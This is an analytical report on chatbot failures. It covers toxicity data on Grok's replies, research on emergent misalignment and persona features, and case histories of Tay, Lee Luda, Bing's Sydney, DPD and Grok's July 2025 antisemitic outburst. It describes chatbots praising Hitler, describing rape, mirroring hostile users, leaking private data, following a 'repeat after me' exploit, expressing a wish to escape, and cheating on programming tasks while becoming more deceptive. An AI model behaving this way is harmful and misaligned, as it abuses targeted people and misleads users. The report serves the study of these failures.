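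Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 percent, which implies a sample of roughly 400,000. It classed 150 as obscene, 117 as toxic in a general sense, 63 as insulting and 36 as sexually explicit. It classed none as a threat, as severely toxic or as an attack on someone's identity.

The annotators found that Grok rarely became toxic unprompted. The flagged replies mostly came from two kinds of exchange. In one, users asked Grok to play a character. For example, a user asked it to translate a condolence message about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing, and it did. In the other, Grok copied the user's manner without being asked. One user, who had just sworn at it with a slur, asked why a dead animal's feet were twitching in boiling water. Grok gave a factual explanation about heat and muscle proteins, full of profanity.

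That second reply is vulgar but not hateful, and most of the flagged replies seem similar. A chatbot can copy a user's tone without adopting the user's opinions. The harm begins when tone and content are hard to separate, as in a thread of jokes about Jewish surnames.

The low rate should be treated with caution, because no reply in the sample was classed as an identity attack even though the sample includes July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler. Any human reader would count that praise as an attack on Jews. The posts may be missing from the sample. X may have removed the worst ones before the researchers could collect them, which is why they treat 0.09 percent as a lower bound, and they also sampled July at about half the usual rate. Or Detoxify may have missed some posts that were in the sample. Antisemitic posts often rely on hints and memes instead of slurs, and a reply had to score at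 least 0.9 out of 1 to count as an identity attack. If Detoxify did miss some, the same kind of classifier would also be a poor safeguard against such posts.

Migliarini and colleagues also selected for failures. Their annotators read only the flagged replies, so the study can show that toxic replies tended to follow a requested character or a hostile tone, but not how often such requests led to a toxic reply. Other examples in the collection suggest that Grok often kept its own tone. When one user insulted it and asked how a cartoon mermaid would deal with "jewish subversion", it talked about the cartoon and objected to the phrase. The researchers found that it usually responded to trolling by changing the subject in a neutral or playful way. Mirroring therefore does not happen in every hostile thread, though a persistent user can exploit the tendency.

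### When narrow training changes the whole character

The mechanisms described so far leave the model unchanged, and they stop when the offending text leaves the context. Further training alters the model's internal settings, so its effects carry over into every conversation. Researchers had known for some time that even a little extra training can weaken a model's refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples began to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

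Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises whose answers contained security flaws. A model trained this way may praise dictators and recommend crimes, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 percent of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When they trained on nearly the same material but presented the flawed code as examples for a computer security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. Both versions contained the flawed code, so it can't have been the cause by itself. The versions differed in the apparent intention of whoever had written the code.

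Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, perhaps because models trained on the most absurd advice tended to give satirical answers.

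Wang and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened these one at a time in the original GPT-4o to see which produced misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

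The most powerful of the ten features responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it in the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm and satire. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of people during its initial training, including nasty ones. On this account, training the model on bad advice strengthens its imitation of a nasty character, because such a character is good at giving bad advice, and the model then takes on the character's other habits too.

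The toxic persona feature also activates strongly during jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. This suggests that instructions and training can affect the same part of the model. It would also explain why Deshpande and colleagues saw abuse on every subject once they had told ChatGPT to be "a bad person", though nobody has looked for the feature in that older model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work in which narrow examples in the prompt produced broad misalignment without any further training.

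Researchers working with Anthropic reached a similar picture by a simpler method in 2025. To find what they call a persona vector, they compare a model's average internal activity when it displays a trait with its average activity when it does not:

persona vector = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Developers can also use the vector to monitor a model for unwanted changes in character. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the researchers obtained such vectors by giving the same model "evil" and "kind" system prompts, and found that narrow training changed the model's persona broadly.

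Nadaf tested more directly whether the persona comes before the bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, process the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences in four unrelated fields overlapped hundreds of times more than chance would predict. When Nadaf blocked the shared part during bad training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared part to the untouched model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent.

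This is good evidence that the broad misbehaviour in the one model Nadaf tested depends on something the model already contained. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have worked partly by preventing the training from having any effect. Nadaf worked alone, and he leaves open whether the persona came from the initial training or from later stages.

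Other researchers doubt that personas are the right explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that such accounts depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations: a hidden persona that training strengthens, the intention or context that the data implies, and properties of the training process itself. It considers the effect well established across model families, sizes and training methods, but treats its cause as an open question. The first two explanations lead to much the same advice for developers, which is to examine what kind of author the new training data suggests.

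Some results conflict with these findings. When Nadaf repeated the original comparison on his Qwen model, presenting the insecure code as course material gave no protection. Copies trained on the code with that framing gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for copies trained on it without the framing. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, although it became more deceptive. Training on ordinary human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

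These exceptions matter because developers rarely set out to train a public chatbot on thousands of bad answers. They are more likely to reward a style of response, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, or to add data of mixed quality. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on, and Czopek found many false claims among the replies. It is unclear whether xAI used the replies. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it took three-quarters, so it would be hard to predict how many bad examples a given model could be trained on before becoming misaligned.

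### How far a developer can predict the result

The direction of these effects is often predictable. A worse persona makes a chatbot more toxic, and bad training data makes it less trustworthy. Researchers can sometimes detect a problem inside a model before it appears in the model's answers. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though their ordinary tests still found no misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the bad training could predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

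The size of the effect is much harder to predict. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent, far above the rates that Betley and colleagues had found with insecure code. The studies used different questions and judges, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but even within the Betley study the rate more than tripled between one set of questions and the other. Zhang and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad yet uneven, so a developer that tested the wrong questions could miss most of it.

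Allowing a chatbot to give politically incorrect answers doesn't always cause visible harm. On July 15, 2025, a week after Grok's posts about Hitler, xAI brought back a prompt that allowed such answers, and The Decoder describes no second outburst. By then xAI had replaced the underlying model, and a post from Grok's account had announced that the company would block hate speech before publication. xAI may also have removed the instructions about tone that it had blamed for the posts. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these changes made the difference, but permission to be politically incorrect was evidently not enough on its own to repeat the episode.

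Rare failures are also easy to miss in testing. If 0.09 percent of replies are toxic, as in the GrokSet sample, then 100 randomly chosen test replies have only about a 9 percent chance of including a toxic one. A developer would need about 3,300 replies for a 95 percent chance. A developer who concentrates on hostile threads and requests to play a character should find a failure much sooner, because the toxic replies in the sample clustered there.

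## What had chatbot failures already shown before 2025?

By the start of 2025, developers had almost nine years of public chatbot failures to learn from. In most of the early cases, the developer had never built the filter that would have prevented the harm. Critics often cite these failures as warnings against loosening filters, but the early cases are much better evidence of what to test for than of what happens when someone relaxes a working filter.

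### Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked like a flippant 19-year-old American girl, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Two days later the company apologised for it in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), which also explains why it built Tay. About 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and the company wanted to find out whether a similar one would appeal to Americans aged 18 to 24.

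Tay predated the large language models behind today's chatbots. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Microsoft trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. The bot had prepared answers for a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a police officer put in a chokehold in 2014. It relied on associations between words for everything else, and it kept learning from the people who talked to it.

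The easiest way to misuse Tay was to tell it "repeat after me", which didn't depend on this learning. Walker (2016) reported in the magazine *Reason* that this command could make the bot post whatever came next. Members of anonymous message boards soon noticed and began feeding it the most offensive things they could think of, which then appeared under Tay's name on an account owned by Microsoft.

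In about 16 hours online, Microsoft's chatbot Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute. Some praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust or called for genocide, and others abused women and Black people. Tay also joined in harassing real people, including the video game critic Anita Sarkeesian. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst posts, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, but users had already saved copies.

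The same report traced many of the worst posts to the "repeat after me" function. The trade publication eWEEK noted that others seemed to be Tay's own. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes one that its reporter got with very little provocation. The reporter doubted that Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry, since it had failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's. Tay replied with a crude remark about Swift and rape. When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Removing the repeat function would have stopped the copied posts but not these replies.

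Microsoft first blamed a "coordinated effort" by some users. In its later apology, the company said it had built "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. It also admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took full responsibility for not seeing the possibility in advance. But it never named the weakness, so we can't tell whether it meant the repeat function, the learning or both. Microsoft described the stress tests as a way to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which sounds more like checking whether friendly users enjoyed themselves than like red-teaming. The company said it had also prepared for many kinds of abuse, but it published no details that would let outsiders judge the preparation.

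BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported, citing Microsoft sources, that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. These would do little against Holocaust denial, which can be expressed without swear words. The AI specialist Azeem Azhar suggested a cruder safeguard at the time: Tay could refuse to respond to words like "Holocaust" and "genocide", or give a stock reply. This would be a bad case of over-refusal in a general-purpose chatbot, because it would turn away history students asking about these subjects, but it would have done little harm in a bot meant to amuse young adults.

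So Tay is a case of missing filters. Its replies may have grown worse during the day as users taught it, but Microsoft had not loosened any filters. Users also did not have to defeat a safeguard to exploit the repeat function, which by Walker's account was part of the program.

NDTV recalled an earlier warning, the 2014 game *Bot or Not?*, whose bot also learned from its conversations and went wrong after it became popular on Reddit. XiaoIce's success suggested that such failures could be avoided, but New America notes that XiaoIce operated where speech is more restricted, which made it a poor guide to Twitter. The computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argued in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) that anyone who releases software that learns from the public should expect this kind of trouble.

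According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on March 30 while testing it, and the bot posted about drugs before the company took it down again.

### Lee Luda

Unlike Tay, which picked up much of its abuse from strangers in public, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, also known as Iruda, got its material from private conversations. The start-up Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and within a month it had more than 750,000 users.

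Scatter Lab's chatbot said it hated lesbians, used a racial slur for Black people and expressed disgust at trans people, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). It also disclosed personal information, including names, addresses and bank account numbers, Kim (2021) reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*. By January 10, users of another Scatter Lab app were complaining that their conversations seemed to have leaked, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*.

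The cause was how the company had built the bot. Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed people's relationships from their messages on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's privacy regulator found that the company had trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 users, without trying to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses. The bot chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages from women in their twenties.

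Lee Luda could therefore send a stranger something that a real woman had written in private. Couples tell each other their addresses and bank details, and some express prejudices. A hate-speech filter would have caught some of the prejudice but none of the bank details, because they contain no offensive language. Only cleaning the data or checking each reply for personal information would have prevented those leaks.

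Scatter Lab suspended the service on January 12, 20 days after launch. In April the regulator fined it 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the privacy law. Users had agreed to terms that mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator found this too vague for them to have expected a chatbot. It also found that the company had posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 of the messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. In June 2025 a Seoul court ruled in a class action over the use of the messages, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal. The fine concerned privacy and left open what a developer owes people its chatbot insults.

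The filters were missing from the start in this case too. It is still relevant to developers who plan to retrain a working chatbot on new posts or chats, because they import whatever that material contains.

### Bing's Sydney

Microsoft had already been through the failure of Tay when it opened a new version of its Bing search engine to a limited set of users on February 7, 2023. The new Bing included a chatbot built on a large language model from OpenAI. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) referred to a years-long effort to make its AI systems "responsible by design". Within days the chatbot was arguing with users. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him.

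In early 2023, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, that the problems arose in conversations of 15 or more questions. Long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to reflect the tone in which people addressed it, so developers could already read about the tone-matching discussed in the previous section. Microsoft added that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

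Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to accept as stated, because a tester could hold a conversation of 15 questions before any public launch. *The new Bing and Edge*, a later Microsoft post, makes the weaker claim that internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate chats. That may well be true, but it describes Microsoft's testing rather than a limit on what testing can find.

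Someone outside the lab may also have found the problem months earlier. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. On November 23, 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that the bot had turned rude and called him "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, though they resembled what Roose and others saw. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison (2023) links to an archived copy.

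Testing a chatbot with real users is useful only if their complaints reach someone who can act on them. When an early tester complained about Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, the customer service representative who answered did not seem to understand the complaint (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but not for forgetting, after Tay, that users provoke chatbots. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had studied the potential harms thoroughly before release and that much of this work was unprecedented.

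Microsoft corrected the behaviour by limiting how much users could chat with Bing. On February 17, the day after Roose's column and ten days after launch, it announced in another post headed *The new Bing & Edge* a cap of five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. There had been no limit before. The trouble tended to start at 15 exchanges, so the cap could work without any change to the model. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings.

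Many users wanted the longer chats back, and some called the restricted version a lobotomy, as TweakTown reported. Microsoft then relaxed the cap in steps:

| Date (2023) | Exchanges per conversation | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | No limit | No limit |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Later | 15 | 150 |
| By September | 30 | Not given |

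The last two increases allowed conversations as long as those Microsoft had blamed in February, so by then the company must have been relying on something besides the cap. A Microsoft executive quoted by Digital Trends attributed the March increase to steady engineering progress. By September, Parakhin said, hardly anyone reached 30 exchanges, and the limit mainly slowed down automated users.

Sydney's outbursts are an example of missing filters rather than loosened ones, because Microsoft had not yet capped the length of conversations when they happened. Microsoft did loosen a safeguard when it later raised the cap, but it did so fairly carefully. It started with a strict limit, raised it by small amounts and could have stopped at any step.

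### DPD

The best example from these years of a filter that may have loosened by accident is the chatbot of the parcel company DPD. The company had used AI in its customer service chat for several years, successfully by its own account. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer in London, could not get the chatbot to help him track a parcel and began to experiment with it. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that it swore at him and criticised DPD when he told it to. It called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world and wrote a poem about how terrible the company was.

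DPD told the BBC that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that one of Beauchamp's posts had 800,000 views in 24 hours, so even a quick shutdown can come too late to keep a chatbot's output private.

Beauchamp did not disguise his requests, so this was not a jailbreak. Only DPD could have checked whether the update had loosened anything. The update may have removed a restriction or introduced a more compliant model. It is also possible that the chatbot would always have sworn on request and no customer had publicised it. DPD's statement didn't explain what the update had changed, whereas Google explained the tuning behind Gemini's image failure a month later. If DPD's account is right, a regression test with a few rude requests would probably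 have caught the problem before customers did.

The harm was slight and fell mostly on DPD, but the weakness was already well known. The social media company Snap warned users when it launched a chatbot in 2023 that the replies might be biased, incorrect, harmful or misleading. A month before the DPD episode, a car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet for a dollar.

Of the four failures in the table, only DPD's probably began with a loosened filter. Together, the four gave developers ample reason to test how chatbots handle hostile users, private data and long conversations, and to check updates for side effects. Developers could learn much less from them about how far a deliberate instruction to be bolder would change a modern model's behavior.

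| Case | Cause | Harm | Correction | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Missing filters, a repeat function and learning from users | Racist and antisemitic posts, harassment | Offline after about 16 hours | Test with hostile users, and again for each new audience |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Missing filters on private training data and stored replies | Hate speech, exposed personal details | Suspended after 20 days, later fined | Clean the data before training or reuse |
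| Bing's Sydney, 2023 | No limit on long conversations | Hostile and manipulative replies | Cap after 10 days, relaxed in steps | Test long chats and read testers' complaints |
| DPD, 2024 | Probable accidental loosening in an update | Swearing, ridicule of the company | AI disabled within about a day | Rerun safety checks after every update |

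## What happened when Grok was told to be less politically correct?

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler two days after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Given the timing, that instruction may well have contributed, but xAI blamed a different set of instructions, which it said a software update had added by accident, and Musk blamed users. xAI had already had two problems with Grok's prompt that year, and its response to them determines how much outsiders can check about what happened in July.

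### The prompt changes of February and May

In February, soon after the release of Grok 3, xAI patched the prompt to stop Grok from saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Two days later, Grok was instructed to ignore sources that accuse the two men of spreading misinformation, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. Fortune reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and said that Musk had no part in it. Babuschkin called the change "obviously not in line with our values", according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

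Babuschkin also argued that the system had worked, because xAI had let users read the prompt and they had spotted the line. That is a fair argument for openness, but they spotted it after the change was already live.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that the country's white people are being systematically killed, in replies to posts about a cat drinking water and SpongeBob. When users asked why, Grok answered that its creators had instructed it to treat the subject as real. xAI said someone had modified the prompt without authorisation, violating its policies and "core values".

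Many people suspected Musk because the change went live at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. Grok had also contradicted him on the subject a month earlier. Neither fact shows who made the change. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is hard to quickly spread one person's ideology through a model, but that someone could try to force it by editing the system prompt. The irrelevant replies fit that explanation, since the system prompt is part of every conversation.

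xAI fixed the problem within hours. Besides promising to review future changes, it began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that these instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical".

At about the same time, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The shared word may be a coincidence. Grok attributed its statement to the unauthorised change, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot generates explanations of its own behaviour as it does any other reply, and Grok went on to write, falsely, that academics still dispute the death toll. Whatever the cause, Grok had cast doubt on the Holocaust almost two months before xAI published the instruction about political incorrectness.

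### From the announcement to the shutdown

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference, but he didn't say what had changed. On Saturday, Grok said that cuts to weather services by Musk and Trump had contributed to flood deaths in Texas. That weekend it also told a user that Jewish executives dominated the major film studios, and that critics linked this to themes "some view as subversive". Users who tested the new version got some answers that undermined Musk and others that sounded more like right-wing commentators, with less nuance about minorities, according to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*.

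At 4:01 pm Pacific time on Sunday, July 6, xAI added several lines to Grok's published prompt. In these lines, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, allowed it to make politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated", and told it never to mention these instructions unless someone asked directly.

The change may have reached users later than that. The programmer Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, dates it to Monday (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Both dates could be right, because xAI updated the public copy by hand (Willison, 2025, *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*), so Grok may not have begun receiving the new lines when they were published. Hansen considered the new lines more aggressive than the previous prompt, which had only warned Grok not to defer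 automatically to mainstream authority or media. Users complained of an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

Instructions about politics affected much of Grok's work. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that X users had spent months asking it to referee their arguments. Migliarini and colleagues found that the most frequent subjects in the GrokSet sample included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities.

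According to xAI, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input added a second set of instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday, July 7. The posts that made international news appeared the next day.

One of the most widely read threads began with a screenshot of a woman in a video. Asked who she was, Grok tagged an apparently unrelated account with the surname Steinberg, accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the floods, and added "that surname? Every damn time". The far right uses this catchphrase to blame Jews for bad events. Michigan Public reports that the video seems to have been on TikTok since at least 2021, four years before the floods. The thread caught the attention of Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists. Under his post, a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem",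 meaning Jews, and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question".

Grok went on to call itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and neo-Nazi accounts got it to recommend a second Holocaust. In Polish, it abused Prime Minister Donald Tusk and his wife in obscene terms. It also insulted Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother, and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the country's founder. When other users asked, it described in detail how it would break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and policy researcher, and rape him.

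xAI noticed the problem that morning and disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 pm, a little over 16 hours after the code update. To users, the text replies seemed to stop first, while Grok continued to post images for a time. In the evening, Grok's account announced that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts" and had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

xAI also deleted the line about political incorrectness from the published prompt, on Tuesday night according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. If that time and xAI's time for the shutdown are both right, Grok had already stopped replying when the line disappeared. The end of the outburst therefore reveals nothing about whether the line had caused it.

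Musk gave his explanation on Wednesday, July 9, and xAI released Grok 4 the same day. The company published its apology and technical account overnight on July 11 to 12.

### The instructions xAI blamed

A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's full statement, including the instructions that the code update added. Many concern style. Grok was told to reply "just like a human", keep its replies engaging, and reflect the tone, context and language of the post. It was told to be "maximally based", internet slang for ignoring polite opinion, and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It was also told to be extremely skeptical, mention any news related to a post, and leave out links and citations.

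xAI said it had identified the harmful lines through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of an input to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three: the line about offending people, the line about reflecting tone and the line about replying like a human. Together, according to xAI, they made Grok express "unethical or controversial opinions" to engage users and reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

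If the published prompt was also live at the time, the two sets of instructions conflicted, which xAI did not mention. The published prompt allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated, while the appended instructions told Grok not to cite anything. A claim could still have been well substantiated without a citation, but readers would have found it harder to notice when it wasn't.

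The instruction to mention related news may also have contributed, since it would help explain why Grok connected an old video with that week's floods. But xAI did not list that instruction among the causes, and Grok also seems to have been interacting with the Steinberg account in another thread, which could explain the mistake equally well.

xAI described the failure as an accident, which is more convenient for the company than a failure caused by a policy Musk had announced. But the wording xAI blamed closely resembles the wording it had deliberately published the day before the update. Even if xAI's statement is entirely true, an instruction to disregard political correctness was one of the causes.

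### Testing the three explanations

The two sets of instructions overlapped for only part of the week, so the timing offers a rough natural experiment.

| Period (Pacific time) | Published "politically incorrect" line | Appended instructions | What Grok did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 4 to 4 pm on July 6 | Not yet public | Not active | Repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood, but also criticised Musk and Trump |
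| 4 pm on July 6 to 11 pm on July 7 | Public | Not active | Leaned further right in its answers |
| 11 pm on July 7 to 3:13 pm on July 8 | Public | Active | Praised Hitler, abused politicians, described a rape |
| From mid-July | Back, with a stricter condition | Deleted, according to xAI | No comparable outburst in The Decoder's account |

The published line appeared about 31 hours before the code update. If it had been enough on its own to make Grok praise Hitler, such posts should have appeared on Sunday night or Monday, but press reports date them to Tuesday. This suggests that the line was not a sufficient cause. The evidence is not decisive, because Hansen's date would shorten the interval, a post can take hours to attract attention, and X deleted many posts before anyone could compile a full record.

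The New York Times came closest to an outside replication when it tested xAI's old prompts, but it used survey questions about politics rather than hostile threads on X. Its results show that the published prompt lines could change the opinions Grok expressed, but not whether they could make it abusive.

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubted that the published line was the main cause and thought a change in training was more likely. He told Engadget that he would prevent hateful replies through post-training, or at least run a program to detect them, and that relying on one line in a prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He spoke before xAI published the appended instructions, so he was not responding to its later explanation.

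The appended instructions fit the timing better. The worst reported posts fall within the 16 hours when xAI says the instructions were active, and the instruction to reflect the tone of a thread matches the way Grok went along with Torba's followers. xAI also says it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the behaviour, and found that deleting the instructions stopped it. This is the only direct test of any of the explanations, but xAI ran it on its own product and published neither the replies nor the number of trials.

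Outsiders can check part of xAI's account against the published prompts. The appended line about not blindly deferring to mainstream authority or media matches Hansen's description of the earlier prompt, and the "extremely skeptical" wording had been public since May. Both facts support xAI's claim that the material was old. Willison could not find the line about offending people in the published history, but it could be older than May, when publication began. If so, Grok may have followed it for a time without praising Hitler, and something else must have made the line more dangerous in July.

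Some evidence supports Musk's claim that Grok was "too eager to please" users. Neo-Nazis asked for the remarks about a second Holocaust, and other users asked for the descriptions of rape. xAI said it shut Grok down because of "increased abusive usage", which suggests that people rushed to provoke it after the first posts spread.

But the remark about the surname Steinberg came in reply to a question about who a woman was. Engadget also reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without being asked. Messing thought Musk was partly right but that manipulation could not explain all the posts.

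Musk's explanation also does little to explain the timing. People had been trying to provoke Grok for months, so their attempts can't explain why it complied on July 8 in particular. Something must have made it more compliant, and the instruction to mirror users' tone is an obvious candidate. If so, Musk was describing an effect of the instruction that xAI later named as the cause.

Musk described Grok itself as too eager to please, which suggests a fault in its training, whereas xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". But in its first statement, on the night of July 8, the company had talked of updating the model "where training could be improved". The remarks about Hollywood also came before both the published line and the code update, so either Grok was already prone to such replies or xAI had changed something by July 4 that it has not described.

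The evidence best supports a combination of these causes. Grok's refusals were already weak, the appended instructions probably triggered the worst posts, and users then made the episode much larger. The published line may also have contributed, but the evidence can't show how much. These causes don't explain why the replies reached the public. xAI didn't announce until July 8 that it was banning hate speech before Grok's posts were published, so until then it presumably had no output classifier for such posts, or one that missed them.

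### Grok 4 and the return of the line

Tests of Grok 4 soon showed that a model can pick up a political slant without being instructed to. On July 10 Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and researcher, published tests in which he asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. When Howard asked about New York's mayoral election, it looked at polls and then at Musk's posts, according to SpaceDaily. It found no recent post about the election, but still noted that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision".

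xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that the model reasoned its way there. Grok 4 knew that it was an AI without opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said and aligned itself with that. This is plausible, and it means that editing the prompt could only cover up the habit. A developer's comment in the prompt itself said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that xAI was working on a fix to the model, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports.

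In the meantime, xAI changed the prompt. On July 15 it told Grok that its responses must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also added a line telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. This was meant to prevent a repeat of the surname failure, in which Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, had called itself Hitler.

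Reports disagree about when xAI removed and restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect. Field wrote on July 15, in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, that xAI had removed it briefly and restored it "in recent days". The New York Times reported that it returned on July 15, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says that day's update seemed to remove it. xAI kept more than one prompt file, so the reports most likely describe different versions of Grok. The Times was testing the version that posts on X, while BusinessGhana was writing about Grok 4.

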